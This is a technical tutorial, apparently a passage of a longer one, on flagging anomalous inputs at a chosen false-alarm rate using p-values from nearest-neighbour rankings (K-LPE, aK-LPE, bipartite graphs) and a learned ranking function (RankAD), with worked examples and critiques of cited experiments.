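# Flagging unusual inputs at a chosen false-alarm rate: p-values from nearest-neighbour and learned rankings

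## What a false-alarm level promises, and why p-values deliver it

Anomaly detection means picking out inputs that do not come from the same distribution as a set of normal data. Banks use it to detect card fraud, network administrators use it to detect intrusions, and manufacturers use it to detect machine faults. It also applies to deployed machine-learning models, such as image classifiers and language models, because users eventually send them inputs unlike anything their developers trained or tested them on. A model's answers to such inputs may be wrong without looking wrong, so a detector can check inputs before they reach the model and send the unusual ones to a person instead.

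The people who build such a detector usually have plenty of normal inputs, since ordinary service keeps producing them, but they rarely have examples of what will go wrong. They also have limited time to review alerts. Suppose 100,000 ordinary inputs arrive each day and reviewers can check 500 alerts. A detector that mistakenly flags 1 ordinary input in 100 produces 1,000 false alerts a day, twice as many as the reviewers can check. At 1 in 1,000, it produces 100, which leaves time for the alerts that matter. The operator therefore wants to choose the false-alarm rate in advance, using only normal data.

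### The test and its two errors

Statisticians treat flagging an unusual input as a hypothesis test. Each input is a list of numbers, such as the internal values that a language model computes from a text. We call the normal data nominal and write f₀ for their density, which is high where nominal inputs are common and low where they are rare. The hypothesis is that a new input η came from the nominal distribution, and flagging η means rejecting that hypothesis.

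The detector can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is a nominal input that it flags, and a miss is an anomaly, an input from some other distribution, that it fails to flag. The false-alarm rate is the probability that a nominal input is flagged. The level, written α, is the false-alarm rate the operator asks for, such as 0.01. Power is the probability that an anomaly is flagged, so the miss rate is one minus the power. Root, Saligrama and Qian (2018), in *Learning Minimum Volume Sets and Anomaly Detectors from KNN Graphs*, describe the detector's task using an acceptance region A, the set of inputs the detector does not flag. A must hold at least 1 − α of the nominal probability and, subject to that, as little as possible of the anomalies' probability.

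The false-alarm rate depends only on the nominal distribution, so we can estimate it from a sample of normal data. Power depends on where the anomalies fall, and in this setting nobody has seen any. The operator can therefore set the false-alarm level but not the power, and can only hope that the power is high.

A level of 0.01 means that 1% of nominal inputs trigger an alert, not that 1% of alerts are false. The share of alerts that are false also depends on how common anomalies are. On a day with no anomalies, for example, every alert is false, whatever the level.

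Most detectors give each input a numerical score, with higher scores for more normal inputs, and flag inputs that score below a threshold. Using such a detector requires choosing that threshold.

### From a score to a p-value

Converting the score to a p-value makes that decision easy. In *Anomaly Detection with Score functions based on Nearest Neighbor Graphs*, Zhao and Saligrama (2009) use the term for any mapping from inputs to the interval from 0 to 1 whose values are uniformly distributed on nominal data. This means that for any α in that interval, a nominal input has a p-value of at most α with probability α. For example, its p-value is at most 0.01 with probability 0.01. A detector that flags all inputs with p-values of at most α, and only those inputs, therefore has a false-alarm rate of α.

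Any score s yields such a p-value. Define p(η) as the probability that a nominal input scores no higher than η:

p(η) = P₀( s(X) ≤ s(η) ),

where X is a random nominal input and P₀ is nominal probability. To see that this is uniform, let q be the score that a fraction α of nominal inputs fall at or below. Then p(η) ≤ α holds exactly when s(η) ≤ q, and for a nominal input that has probability α. The reasoning needs the scores to be free of ties, meaning that no single score value has positive probability. With ties, the chance that a nominal p-value is α or less can drop below α but cannot exceed it, so the detector errs towards too few false alarms.

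If the nominal distribution is standard normal (mean 0, standard deviation 1) and the score is its density, a test value of 2 scores about 0.054. The points with no higher density are those at 2 or above and those at −2 or below. Each tail holds about 0.023 of the probability, so p is about 0.046. A detector at level 0.05 flags the input, and one at level 0.01 does not. The p-value is the share of nominal inputs at least as unusual as this one, not the probability that this one is nominal, which again would require knowing how common anomalies are.

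With the density itself as the score, p becomes what the anomaly-detection literature calls the p-value function:

p(η) = P₀( f₀(X) ≤ f₀(η) ),

the nominal probability of drawing a point whose density is no higher than that of η.

### The smallest region that holds the normal data

A geometric argument leads to the same rule. The minimum volume set is the region with the smallest volume among those that contain at least a fraction 1 − α of the nominal probability, and the rule flags everything outside it. *Weak Signals and Heavy Tails* (2025) describes such sets as an extension of quantiles from one dimension to many. For the standard normal and α = 0.05, the minimum volume set is the interval from −1.96 to 1.96, which has length 3.92. Other intervals that hold 95% are longer. One that leaves out 4% on the left and 1% on the right runs from −1.75 to 2.33 and has length 4.08, and one that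 leaves out 5% on the right and nothing on the left is infinitely long.

The smallest region that holds 1 − α of the probability consists of the points where the density is highest. Let L be the set of points with density at least t, with t chosen so that L holds exactly 1 − α of the probability, and let A be any other region that holds at least as much. The part of A outside L must then hold at least as much probability as the part of L that A leaves out. Since the density is lower outside L, the part of A outside L must also have at least as much volume as the part of L that A leaves out. A is therefore no smaller than L.

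The link to the p-value follows in a line. A point belongs to L when its density is at least t, and that is the same as saying that at least a fraction α of nominal inputs have density no higher than its own, or p(η) ≥ α. Flagging p(η) ≤ α thus amounts to flagging everything outside the minimum volume set, apart from points exactly on the boundary, which have probability zero. Qian, Root and colleagues (2014), in *A Rank-SVM Approach to Anomaly Detection*, state this equivalence as a lemma. (One line of their paper gives the set as the points with p at least 1 − α. The bound should be α, as Root and colleagues have it. For the standard normal, p ≥ 0.95 would pick out a sliver around zero that holds 5% of the data.)

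The lemma requires the density to have no flat regions, meaning no region of positive volume where it takes a single positive value. Under assumptions of this kind, according to *Mass Volume Curves and Anomaly Ranking* (2017), the minimum volume set is unique up to differences of zero volume and has exactly the requested mass. A uniform nominal distribution on an interval violates this condition. Every nominal point has the same density and a p-value of 1, so the p-value rule flags none of them. The minimum volume set with 95% of the mass is also not unique, because any subset that holds 95% of the interval is equally small.

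### When the rule misses the fewest anomalies

The argument so far establishes validity, meaning that the false-alarm rate is the one the operator asked for. Papers on the subject often claim optimality as well, which means that no other rule at the same level misses fewer anomalies. The two claims rest on different assumptions, and validity needs far weaker ones.

A detector can be valid but useless. If it ignores the input and uses a uniform random number between 0 and 1 as the p-value, the p-value is uniform on nominal data, so the false-alarm rate is exactly α, but the power is also α. *On the Foundations of Adversarial Single-Class Classification* (2010) mentions a more realistic example, the minimax probability machine, which bounds the false-alarm rate of its region but does not necessarily return the region of minimum volume.

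For optimality, Zhao and Saligrama make an assumption about the anomalies. The test input comes from a mixture

f = (1 − π) f₀ + π f₁,

where f₁ is a known density and π is the unknown weight on it. The nominal hypothesis is π = 0 and the alternative is π > 0. They define the p-value through the likelihood ratio f₁/f₀, which measures how much more likely a point is under f₁ than under the nominal density:

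p(η) = P₀( f₁(X)/f₀(X) ≥ f₁(η)/f₀(η) ).

They then prove (Theorem 1) that flagging p(η) ≤ α is the uniformly most powerful test at level α, meaning that no rule with a false-alarm rate of at most α has more power for any π > 0. If f₁ is uniform, the ratio is largest where f₀ is smallest, and the definition reduces to the density-based p-value function. In that case, the minimum volume set is the best acceptance region.

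The reason is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, by which the most powerful rule, when both densities are known, flags the points with the highest ratio of alternative density to nominal density. Here that ratio is (1 − π) + π f₁/f₀. It rises with f₁/f₀ whatever the value of π, so the same rule is most powerful for all of them. Zhao and Saligrama sketch their own proof in terms of the p-value, which is uniform under the nominal hypothesis and has a decreasing density under the alternative. Anomalies are therefore most over-represented at low p-values, so a detector with a fixed false-alarm rate should flag the points with the lowest p-values.

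How well a rule detects anomalies depends heavily on whether its assumption about f₁ holds. With the standard normal still as nominal and α = 0.05, the density rule flags values beyond 1.96 on either side, and a one-sided rule flags values above 1.645. Both are valid, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. If anomalies spread evenly between −10 and 10, the density rule catches about 80% of them and the one-sided rule about 42%. If they instead follow a normal distribution with mean 3 and standard deviation 1, the density rule catches 85% and the one-sided rule 91%. If the anomaly is a sensor stuck near its average reading, with values scattered around 0 with standard deviation 0.1, the density rule catches practically none of these values because they look more typical than most nominal data.

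Root and colleagues start their paper with a broader test, "the input follows f₀" against "it does not". No single rule is most powerful against an alternative that wide, as the second comparison shows, and they return to the mixture with f₁ for their theorem. They also give a reason to prefer small acceptance regions without assuming that anomalies are uniform. If the anomalies' density never exceeds some constant C, the miss rate is at most C times the volume of the acceptance region, so shrinking the region lowers the worst-case miss rate. This is useful when anomalies are spread out. For the stuck sensor, C is about 4 and the bound is more than 15, which is uninformative because a probability can never exceed 1.

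The word "volume" can imply the same assumption. In *Learning Minimum Volume Sets*, Scott and Nowak (2006) define the sets relative to a reference measure, a rule for assigning sizes to regions, of which ordinary volume is one choice. Qian and colleagues note in a footnote that choosing ordinary volume corresponds to assuming that anomalies are uniformly distributed. An operator who expects anomalies in a particular direction could choose a different measure. Most have no such expectation, and for them uniformity is a default rather than a finding about the world.

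Theorem 1 also assumes that f₀ is known. In practice it is unknown, so a detector's level and power both depend on how well a finite sample represents f₀.

### Why a raw threshold falls short

An operator might hope to skip the p-value and put a cutoff directly on the score. The trouble is that the same cutoff means different things in different places. Flagging density below 0.054 gives a false-alarm rate of 4.6% for one standard normal number. For two independent standard normal numbers the rate is 34%, for three it is about 96%, and from four on the density never reaches 0.054 at all and the detector flags everything. A change of units is enough to shift the scale: record a length in centimetres where it used to be in metres and its density falls by a factor of 100, while the p-value function stays put. (A nonlinear change of features can reorder the points as well, and then the p-value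 moves too.)

A more serious candidate is the one-class support vector machine, which Schölkopf, Williamson and colleagues (2000), in *Support Vector Method for Novelty Detection*, designed with a setting for exactly this purpose. They argued that estimating a full density is harder than the task requires, and that it suffices to find a region where most of the data lie. The method maps each training point xᵢ into a high-dimensional space by way of a kernel k(xᵢ, x), a measure of similarity that, in the common Gaussian form, is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 with distance. In that space it looks for the flat surface that separates the data from the origin by the widest margin, while letting some points fall on the wrong side at a cost. The result is a function

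g(x) = Σ γᵢ k(xᵢ, x) − ρ,

and the detector flags x when g(x) is negative. The weights γᵢ are zero or positive and sum to 1, and no weight may exceed 1/(νn), where n is the number of training points and ν is a number between 0 and 1 that the user picks.

Every training point outside the region carries the maximum weight allowed by that cap. Since the weights sum to 1, at most νn points, a fraction ν of the training set, can lie outside. Schölkopf and colleagues also prove that, for data without discrete components and a suitable kernel, the fraction outside converges to ν as the sample grows. Setting ν = α therefore seems a natural way to get a false-alarm level.

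On finite data, ν controls the false-alarm rate only loosely. In toy problems, Schölkopf and colleagues found that ν = 0.5 left 43%, 47% and 38% of the training points outside the region, depending on the data and the kernel width, and ν = 0.1 left 3% outside. New nominal inputs may fall outside more often, because they were not used to fit the region. The paper's guarantee for new inputs applies to a region widened by a margin, not the one the detector uses. Qian and colleagues write that the method has no natural control over the false-alarm rate. That is too strong, given the limit result, but that result offers little assurance for a detector built from a few hundred or a few thousand points.

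Thomas, Feuillard and Gramfort (2015), in *Calibration of One-Class SVM for MV set estimation*, also found problems with the shape of the region. On samples from a mixture of Gaussians, they set ν to capture 95% of the mass, and no kernel width gave a good approximation of the true minimum volume set. With ν = 0.4 and 1,000 points, the region was far from the target, but the function thresholded to produce it followed the tail of the density well, so the ordering was usable even though the cutoff was wrong.

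Changing the cutoff of a trained machine works only within limits, because the method is designed to estimate one level set at a time. Qian and colleagues trained it with ν = 0.03 on 1,000 points from a mixture of two Gaussians and then varied the cutoff. The outermost contour matched the true density contour, but the inner ones were scaled copies of it, whereas the true inner contours close in on the two peaks. A consistency result by Vert and Vert, summarised by Thomas and colleagues, explains why. With enough data and a well-chosen kernel width, the learned function approaches the density where the density is low but flattens out above a certain density, so it can't be used to rank the more typical points.

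For a very different level, the operator has to retrain with a new ν, and the new region need not contain the old one or fit inside it. An input could then be anomalous at level 0.01 but normal at level 0.05, which makes no sense and rules out giving it a single p-value. Thresholding one p-value function avoids this problem, since any input with p ≤ 0.01 also has p ≤ 0.05. Thomas and colleagues take a similar approach with the one-class machine. They fix ν at a generous value, learn the function once on part of the data, and use the rest to set the offset ρ so that the desired share of held-out points falls inside the region. Different offsets on the same function give nested regions, at least for levels near the target. Getting every level from one fit requires estimating the whole ordering by density, which can be done from distances between neighbouring data points without estimating the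 density itself.

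## Step 1: Rank normal data by nearest-neighbour distance

Points in sparse regions have more distant neighbours than points in crowded ones, so a detector can rank inputs from typical to unusual by how far away their neighbours are. Zhao and Saligrama's 2009 detector uses this ranking. It measures the distance from the new input to its K-th nearest training point, and does the same for every training point. It then estimates the p-value as the share of training points whose distance is at least as large as the new input's.

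### Why neighbour distance stands in for density

Take a ball of radius r around a point x in d dimensions. If the density hardly changes inside the ball, the ball holds a nominal probability of about f₀(x) · c · rᵈ, where c is the volume of a ball of radius 1. Of n training points, about n times that number fall inside. The distance R(x) from x to its K-th nearest neighbour is the radius at which the count reaches K, so

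K ≈ n · f₀(x) · c · R(x)ᵈ.

With K and n fixed, R(x) must be large where f₀(x) is small. For 1,000 draws from the standard normal and K = 16, the sixteenth neighbour of a point at 0, where the density is 0.399, is about 0.02 away. At 2, where the density is 0.054, it is about 0.15 away. The density is 7.4 times lower and the distance 7.4 times greater. (In two dimensions the distance would grow only by the square root of 7.4.)

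Solving the formula for f₀(x) would give a density estimate, but the detector needs only the order of the points. Qian and colleagues prove why in a lemma in their 2014 paper. If a score puts points in the same order as the density, comparing scores is the same as comparing densities. By the law of large numbers, the fraction of training points that score no higher than η then converges to p(η) as the sample grows. The negative of the K-th-neighbour distance is approximately such a score.

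The formula fails far from the data, where no small ball contains K points. At 4, it gives a distance of about 60 to the sixteenth neighbour, but the true distance is under 2, because the sixteenth-largest of 1,000 draws lies near 2.1. A density estimate would be badly wrong there, but the ordering still holds because the distance keeps growing as the input moves away from the data.

### The K-LPE procedure

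Zhao and Saligrama call their method localized p-value estimation, or K-LPE when it uses the K-th neighbour. It has four steps:

1. For each training point xᵢ, find the distance R(xᵢ) to its K-th nearest neighbour among the other training points, and store it.
2. For a new input η, find the distance R(η) to its K-th nearest training point.
3. Compute the empirical rank, the fraction of training points whose distance is at least as large:

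   p̂(η) = (1/n) · #{ i : R(xᵢ) ≥ R(η) }.

4. Flag η if p̂(η) ≤ α.

Suppose the training set has nine numbers and K = 2. The table gives the distances for each training point and for two test points. The last two columns are for variants described below.

| Point | 1st neighbour | 2nd neighbour | Average of the two | Neighbours within 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 12 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
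| 13 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 3 |
| 14.5 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.55 | 3 |
| 16.1 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.75 | 2 |
| 18 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2 |
| 20.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3 | 1 |
| 24 | 3.5 | 6 | 4.75 | 0 |
| 30 | 6 | 9.5 | 7.75 | 0 |
| Test: 27 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Test: 40 | 10 | 16 | 13 | 0 |

The test point at 27 lies 3 from both 24 and 30, so its second-neighbour distance is 3. Four training points have a distance of at least 3, namely 10, 20.5, 24 and 30, and the rank is 4/9. The test point at 40 is 10 from its nearest neighbour and 16 from its second. No training point is that isolated, so its rank is 0. At α = 0.05 the detector passes 27 and flags 40. (A rank of 0 is not a valid p-value, which Step 4 corrects.)

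The result for 27 is suspicious because 27 ranks as more typical than the training point at 24, whose rank is 2/9, even though 24 is closer to the bulk of the data. This happens because 27 sits midway between two points. Its rank would be 2/9 with K = 1 and 1/9 with K = 3, so nine points are too few for a stable ranking.

Many neighbour-search routines, given a training point, return that same point as its nearest neighbour, at distance 0. If the code keeps this match, every training distance becomes the distance to the previous neighbour, while the test distances stay the same. The rank of 27 would then drop from 4/9 to 2/9, and the detector would raise too many false alarms.

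*Quantifying Statistical Significance of Deep Nearest Neighbor Anomaly Detection via Selective Inference* (2025) also uses nearest neighbours to compute a p-value, but its null hypothesis is that the test input's true signal equals the mean true signal of its k nearest normal training points. This p-value concerns the gap between an input and its neighbours, while K-LPE estimates the share of nominal inputs at least as isolated as the test input. The operator's false-alarm level refers to that share.

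### Counting neighbours or averaging distances

The fixed-radius variant, ε-LPE, turns the measurement around. It fixes a radius ε and counts the training points N(x) within that distance of x. A high count means high density, so the rank is

p̂(η) = (1/n) · #{ i : N(xᵢ) ≤ N(η) }.

With ε = 3 in the example, the test point at 27 has two neighbours, and six of the nine training points have two or fewer, so its rank is 6/9. The test point at 40 has none, but neither do the training points at 24 and 30, so its rank is 2/9. No input can rank lower than that, however remote, so a detector at level 0.05 would never flag anything. With a radius of 6, every training point has at least one neighbour, and the rank of 40 falls to 0. In general, the rank can't fall below the fraction of training points with no neighbours, so ε has to be large enough to keep that fraction below α. Zhao and Saligrama preferred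 K-LPE in practice because K was easier to choose.

The averaged variant, aK-LPE, comes from Qian and Saligrama (2012), in *New statistic in P-value estimation for anomaly detection*. It replaces the K-th distance with an average over the nearest neighbours. Qian, Root and Saligrama (2015), in *Learning Efficient Anomaly Detectors from K-NN Graphs*, write it as

G(x) = (1/K) · (D₁(x) + D₂(x) + … + D_K(x)),

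where Dⱼ(x) is the distance to the j-th nearest neighbour, and they mention that the 2012 definition differs slightly. The rank is the same as before with G in place of R. An average depends less on the exact position of any one neighbour. In the example, G is 3 for the test point at 27, three training points have values at least that large, and the rank is 3/9.

Their formula counts only training points with strictly larger values. It would leave out 20.5, whose average is also exactly 3, and make this rank 2/9. Ties have probability zero for continuous measurements, but they are common in rounded or categorical data. The strict version flags more inputs there, so counting tied points too is the safer convention.

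All three versions treat anomalies as uniformly distributed. An operator who knows the anomaly density f₁ can use it by comparing N(x)/f₁(x) instead of N(x) in ε-LPE. For K-LPE, the matching quantity is R(x)ᵈ · f₁(x), with larger values more anomalous. (The footnote in which Zhao and Saligrama give this formula leaves out the power d and has the inequality the wrong way round, as setting f₁ constant shows.)

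### Why the rank converges to the p-value

Zhao and Saligrama prove that, for any fixed test point, the K-LPE rank converges to p(η) with probability 1 as the training set grows. Root and colleagues give a fuller version of the proof, and both versions have three parts.

R(η) and R(xᵢ) are correlated because η and the training points share the same pool of neighbours. The first part of the proof removes this dependence by splitting the training set into S₁, with m + 1 points, and S₂, with m points. It computes R(η) from the points in S₂, and R(xᵢ) for each xᵢ in S₁ from the other m points in S₁. R(η) and R(xᵢ) are then independent, and each is based on m candidate neighbours.

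The second part shows that neighbour counts increase with density. For a fixed radius ε and a point x in S₁, the number of other S₁ points within ε of x is a binomial count with m trials. Its success probability q(x) is the nominal probability of the ball of radius ε around x. A Chernoff bound limits how often this count strays far from its mean, m · q(x). If the density is smooth, q(x) divided by the volume of the ball is close to f₀(x) for small ε. So if the density is higher at η than at x, the ball around η almost certainly contains more points once m is large. The expected rank therefore approaches the probability that a nominal point has a density no higher than that of η, which is p(η).

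The radius has to shrink so that the density is nearly constant inside the ball, but slowly enough that the count keeps growing. Zhao and Saligrama let ε shrink in proportion to m^(−3/(5d)). The volume of the ball then shrinks as m^(−3/5) and the expected count grows as m^(2/5), which gives the growth rate for K. If at least K points lie within ε of η and fewer than K lie within ε of x, then η's K-th neighbour is closer to η than x's K-th neighbour is to x.

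The third part shows that the rank itself settles near its expected value. The rank is an average of m terms, but the terms share neighbours, so the ordinary law of large numbers does not apply. McDiarmid's inequality does. It applies to any function that changes only a little when one of its inputs changes. A single training point can be among the K nearest neighbours of at most γK others, where γ is a constant that depends on the dimension, so moving it changes the rank by at most γK/m. With K = c · m^(2/5), the probability that the rank is more than δ from its expected value is at most

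2 · exp( −2δ² m^(1/5) / (c²γ²) ).

These probabilities have a finite sum over all m, so with probability 1 the rank strays by more than δ only finitely often.

The theorem needs several conditions:

- The training points are independent draws from f₀, and the test point plays no part in choosing them.
- The density is smooth, with bounded second derivatives. The 2009 version also requires it to stay above some positive constant wherever it is not zero. Root and colleagues drop that requirement and bound the gradient instead.
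- The density has no flat regions, since points of equal density have no correct order for the distances to recover.
- K grows with the sample, as about n^(2/5) for K-LPE. For averaged distances, Qian, Root and Saligrama state the result with K of order n^(1/2).

The lower bound on the density excludes normal distributions, whose density falls towards zero in the tails, and so excludes some of the data on which Zhao and Saligrama tested the method. The theorem also covers the split version, while the procedure uses all n points for both purposes. Finally, the value of K in the proof depends on f₀(η), which is unknown and varies between test points. This dependence looks harmless because, in K-LPE, ε appears only in the proof, so one could fix K and let ε vary with η instead.

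More important for an operator, the theorem describes a limit and guarantees almost nothing for samples of realistic size. In one dimension, where γ is 2, the bound above comes to 1.96 with c = 1, a million points in each half and a tolerance δ of 0.05. This is uninformative, because a probability can't exceed 1. *Statistical Analysis of Nearest Neighbor Methods for Anomaly Detection* (Gu, Akoglu and Rinaldo, 2019) does derive finite-sample guarantees for a more general quantity, the distance-to-measure, and uses them to bound how often a detector misclassifies anomalies in various settings. The early evidence on K-LPE's own false-alarm rate, however, comes from experiments.

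### The 2009 experiments

Zhao and Saligrama first tested the method on Banana, an artificial two-dimensional benchmark with two classes. They trained on 109 points from one class and tested on 108 more points from that class and 183 from the other, which served as anomalies. (A figure caption gives the training size as 400.) Setting α = 0.05 gave a false-alarm rate of 0.06, and α = 0.08 gave 0.09.

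These rates are close to the target, but the test was too small to detect a moderate error. With 108 nominal test points, a detector with a true rate of 0.05 raises 5.4 false alarms on average, and the observed rate has a standard error of about 0.02. A true rate of 0.03 or 0.09 would also be consistent with the first result.

Zhao and Saligrama also varied K from 2 to 12 and plotted ROC curves, which show power against false-alarm rate as the threshold moves. The curves barely differed, and all lay above the one-class support vector machine's curve. The support vector machine had an advantage in this comparison, because they chose its kernel width using the test labels, which a real operator would not have.

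A second artificial example compared K-LPE with the best possible detector. The nominal data came from two elongated Gaussians centred at (8, 0) and (−8, 0), and the anomalies came from a broad Gaussian between and around them. Because both densities were known, Zhao and Saligrama could compute the optimal ROC curve. With K = 6 and 160 training points, the K-LPE curve, averaged over 15 trials, was very close to the optimal one. With 40 points it was lower. This is encouraging for small samples, but the data were two-dimensional and the anomalies were spread almost uniformly, as the method assumes.

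The real data sets had more dimensions. The experiment on USPS handwritten digits, which have 256 pixels each, used 400 images of the digit 0 for training, with K = 9, and tested on 367 other zeros and 33 images of other digits. Both the preprint and the published paper report that "α = 0.5" gave a false-positive rate of 6.1% and a false-alarm rate of 5.7%. The level must be a slip for 0.05, since a detector at level 0.5 should flag about 180 of the 367 zeros. The two percentages also cannot both refer to nominal images. The 5.7% matches 21 of the 367 zeros, and the 6.1% matches 2 of the 33 other digits, presumably those that the detector missed. If so, the false-alarm rate is 5.7%, which is within one standard error (about 1.1 percentage points) of the 5% target.

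For two smaller data sets, Wine (13 dimensions, 39 training points) and Ionosphere (34 dimensions, 175 training points), Zhao and Saligrama report only ROC curves, which show how well the method orders inputs but not whether α matches the actual false-alarm rate.

### Geometric entropy minimisation and bipartite graphs

Alfred Hero proposed a different use of neighbour distances in 2006, called geometric entropy minimisation. Sricharan and Hero (2011), in *Efficient anomaly detection using bipartite k-NN graphs*, describe it and offer a faster replacement. The original method searches directly for the most tightly packed part of the data. It adds the test point to the T training points and considers every subset of a chosen size J. For each subset, it links every point to its k nearest neighbours within the subset and adds up the lengths of the links, each raised to a power between 0 and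 d. It keeps the subset with the smallest total and flags the test point if that subset leaves it out.

As the sample grows, the selected subset converges to the region of minimum entropy that holds a fraction J/T of the nominal probability. For an ordinary density, this region is the minimum volume set, so the false-alarm rate converges to 1 − J/T and the power converges to that of the best test against uniform anomalies. The subset is hard to compute because there are so many candidates. Even with only 100 points, there are about 75 million ways to choose 95 of them, and the search must be repeated for every test point.

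Hero therefore also proposed a leave-one-out version, which drops one point from the pooled sample and flags the test point if it is the one dropped. This takes much less computation but fixes the false-alarm rate at 1/(T + 1). The operator has to cut the training set to 19 points for a rate of 0.05, or to 99 points for a rate of 0.01. Because the chosen rate determines the size of the training set, more data cannot improve the detector, and the convergence result no longer applies.

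The bipartite version avoids the search through subsets by splitting the training data into N points to be ranked and M reference points. Each ranked point has links only to its k nearest neighbours in the reference set, so its total link length does not depend on which other ranked points are in the subset. The best subset of size J is therefore the J points with the shortest totals, which can be found by sorting. The p-value estimate is the fraction of ranked points whose total is at least as large as the test point's. This is the K-LPE rank with neighbours taken from a separate set. The total can include just the k-th link or the last few. Sricharan and Hero used only the k-th link in their simulation, so the score was the distance to the k-th neighbour.

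The simulation had 1,000 two-dimensional training points, 900 of them in the reference set. The leave-one-out method took about 60 milliseconds per test point, or 30 seconds for all 500 (the paper gives this total as 3,000 milliseconds). The bipartite method took 97 milliseconds for all 500, because it computes the training distances once and reuses them.

K-LPE does not have to rebuild the neighbour graph for each test point, although Sricharan and Hero claim a similar saving over it on the grounds that it does. R(xᵢ) is defined using only training points, so the detector can store it, as Zhao and Saligrama assume in their own estimate of the computation required. The remaining saving comes from searching a smaller reference set. Qian and colleagues measured it in 2014 on eight data sets with 2,000 training points each. The bipartite method was faster than aK-LPE on seven, by factors of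 about 1.5 to 6. Its AUC (the probability that a random anomaly scores as less normal than a random nominal input) was slightly lower on seven, by 0.004 to 0.017, and clearly higher on the eighth, at 0.823 against 0.753.

Sricharan and Hero also report false-alarm rates on five large data sets. They used 10,000 training points and ranked 1,000 of them. Of these data sets, HTTP and SMTP contain network-intrusion records, and Mulcross is synthetic.

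| Level | HTTP | Forest | Mulcross | SMTP | Shuttle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.007 | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.026 |
| 0.02 | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.014 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| 0.05 | 0.063 | 0.035 | 0.040 | 0.046 | 0.045 |
| 0.10 | 0.136 | 0.071 | 0.096 | 0.099 | 0.079 |
| 0.20 | 0.216 | 0.150 | 0.186 | 0.204 | 0.179 |

Sricharan and Hero call the agreement good, and it is for most entries, but Shuttle at level 0.01 has more than two and a half times the requested false alarms. With 1,000 ranked points, chance should move the true rate at that level by only about 0.003, and ties would lower it. A more likely cause is that the training and test points followed slightly different distributions, though Sricharan and Hero do not investigate this.

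### Choosing K, the metric and the sample

The choice of K balances two errors. When K is small, the distance depends on the chance positions of a few points, and Sricharan and Hero show that this error shrinks as 1/√K. Increasing K widens the ball around each point, so the density is averaged over a larger region, and the resulting error grows as (K/M)^(1/d). A larger K also protects against contaminated training data. If the data contain a few anomalies of the same kind, a new one will lie close to them and pass as normal unless K exceeds their number.

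Zhao and Saligrama suggest K ≈ n^(2/5) as a rule of thumb, which gives about 21 for n = 2,000. The n^(1/2) rate for averaged distances gives about 45. Both rates describe only how K grows with n and leave the constant factor open, so the values used in practice have varied. Qian and colleagues, for example, used K = 10 with averaged distances and 2,000 points.

Whether K should depend on the dimension is less settled. Sricharan and Hero balance the two errors and get a K that grows as M^(2/(2+d)). This is the 2/5 rule in three dimensions, but in ten it is M^(1/6), or about 4 for 2,000 points. Zhao and Saligrama found that the best K was "relatively independent" of the dimension. Both results can hold if data with many coordinates vary in only a few directions, as images of a single digit plausibly do. The balanced K also explains the faster convergence that Sricharan and Hero claim over K-LPE,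 since putting K = M^(2/5) into their error formula gives the rate they report for K-LPE. Even at the faster rate, the mean squared error of the p-value in ten dimensions falls only as T^(−1/6), so halving it takes 64 times as much data.

An operator without labelled anomalies can't tune K by trying values and counting detections. *Bagged Regularized k-Distances for Anomaly Detection* (2023) describes sensitivity to K as a widely acknowledged weakness of distance-based detectors, which otherwise rank among the best on real data. It uses a weighted combination of neighbour distances and chooses the weights without labels, by minimising a bound on the error of the corresponding density estimate. It repeats this on random subsamples and averages the resulting distances.

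This kind of resampling also suits the split versions of the method, where the ranking depends on which points fall in which half. The scores should be averaged before ranking. An average of several ranks is not uniform on nominal data even if each rank is, so comparing it with α would not give a false-alarm rate of α.

The distance metric matters at least as much as K. Euclidean distance sums squared differences across features, so a feature recorded in millimetres instead of metres counts a million times as much. The p-value function does not depend on units, but with a few thousand points the rescaled feature alone can determine which points are neighbours. Zhao and Saligrama scaled the features of their real data sets to between 0 and 1. They also replaced straight-line distance with geodesic distance, the length of the shortest path along the surface on which the data lie. An algorithm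 can estimate this length by adding up short hops between neighbours. If the surface has fewer dimensions than the space around it, convergence depends on the surface's dimension.

Training computes all pairwise distances once, which takes on the order of n²d operations. Each new input then takes on the order of nd operations, because the detector compares it with every training point in every dimension. For 2,000 points and 256 features, this is about half a million coordinate differences per input, which a computer handles easily. For a million points and 4,096 features, it is about 4 billion, and the detector must also keep all the training data in memory. Qian, Root and Saligrama suggest hashing and distributed computation to speed up the search, but their main proposal is to train a fast function that reproduces the ranking, which Step 2 describes.

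## Step 2: Train a fast scoring function on the ranking

RankAD, which Qian and colleagues introduced in 2014, ranks the nominal training points by neighbour distance, then trains a scoring function to put them in roughly the same order. The slow search for neighbours happens only during training, because RankAD scores new inputs with the function alone.

### The procedure

The scoring function comes from a ranking support vector machine, a method that Joachims described in 2002 for ordering search results using records of users' clicks. It learns from pairs of items in which one is marked as better. Anomaly detection has no equivalent of clicks to supply these pairs, so RankAD makes them from neighbour ranks.

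Training has five steps:

1. Compute the empirical rank of each training point from neighbour distances, as in Step 1. Qian and colleagues used averaged distances (aK-LPE).
2. Sort the training points by rank into m groups of equal size, called quantisation levels. Level 1 holds the least typical points and level m the most typical.
3. Form a preference pair (i, j) from every two training points in different levels, with xᵢ the point from the higher level. Call the set of pairs P.
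4. Find the function g that solves

   minimise ½‖g‖² + C · Σ ξᵢⱼ

   subject to g(xᵢ) − g(xⱼ) ≥ 1 − ξᵢⱼ and ξᵢⱼ ≥ 0 for every pair (i, j) in P.

5. Compute g for all n training points and sort the results.

To test a new input η, the detector computes g(η) and uses binary search to count the training scores that are no higher. It then flags η if the resulting rank is at most α:

r̂(η) = (1/n) · #{ i : g(xᵢ) ≤ g(η) } ≤ α.

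With 2,000 training points, the search takes about 11 comparisons. An operator who needs only a yes or no at one level can store a single cutoff score instead.

Under the constraint in step 4, g should score the more normal point of each pair at least 1 higher than the other. The slack ξᵢⱼ is the amount by which a pair falls short of this margin, and a slack above 1 means that g has the pair in the wrong order. The constant C sets how heavily slack is penalised. The norm ‖g‖ is larger for functions that vary more sharply, so minimising the first term makes g smoother. With a small C, g is smooth but gets some pairs wrong, and raising C makes it follow the pairs more closely.

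The solution has the form

g(x) = Σ βᵢ k(xᵢ, x),

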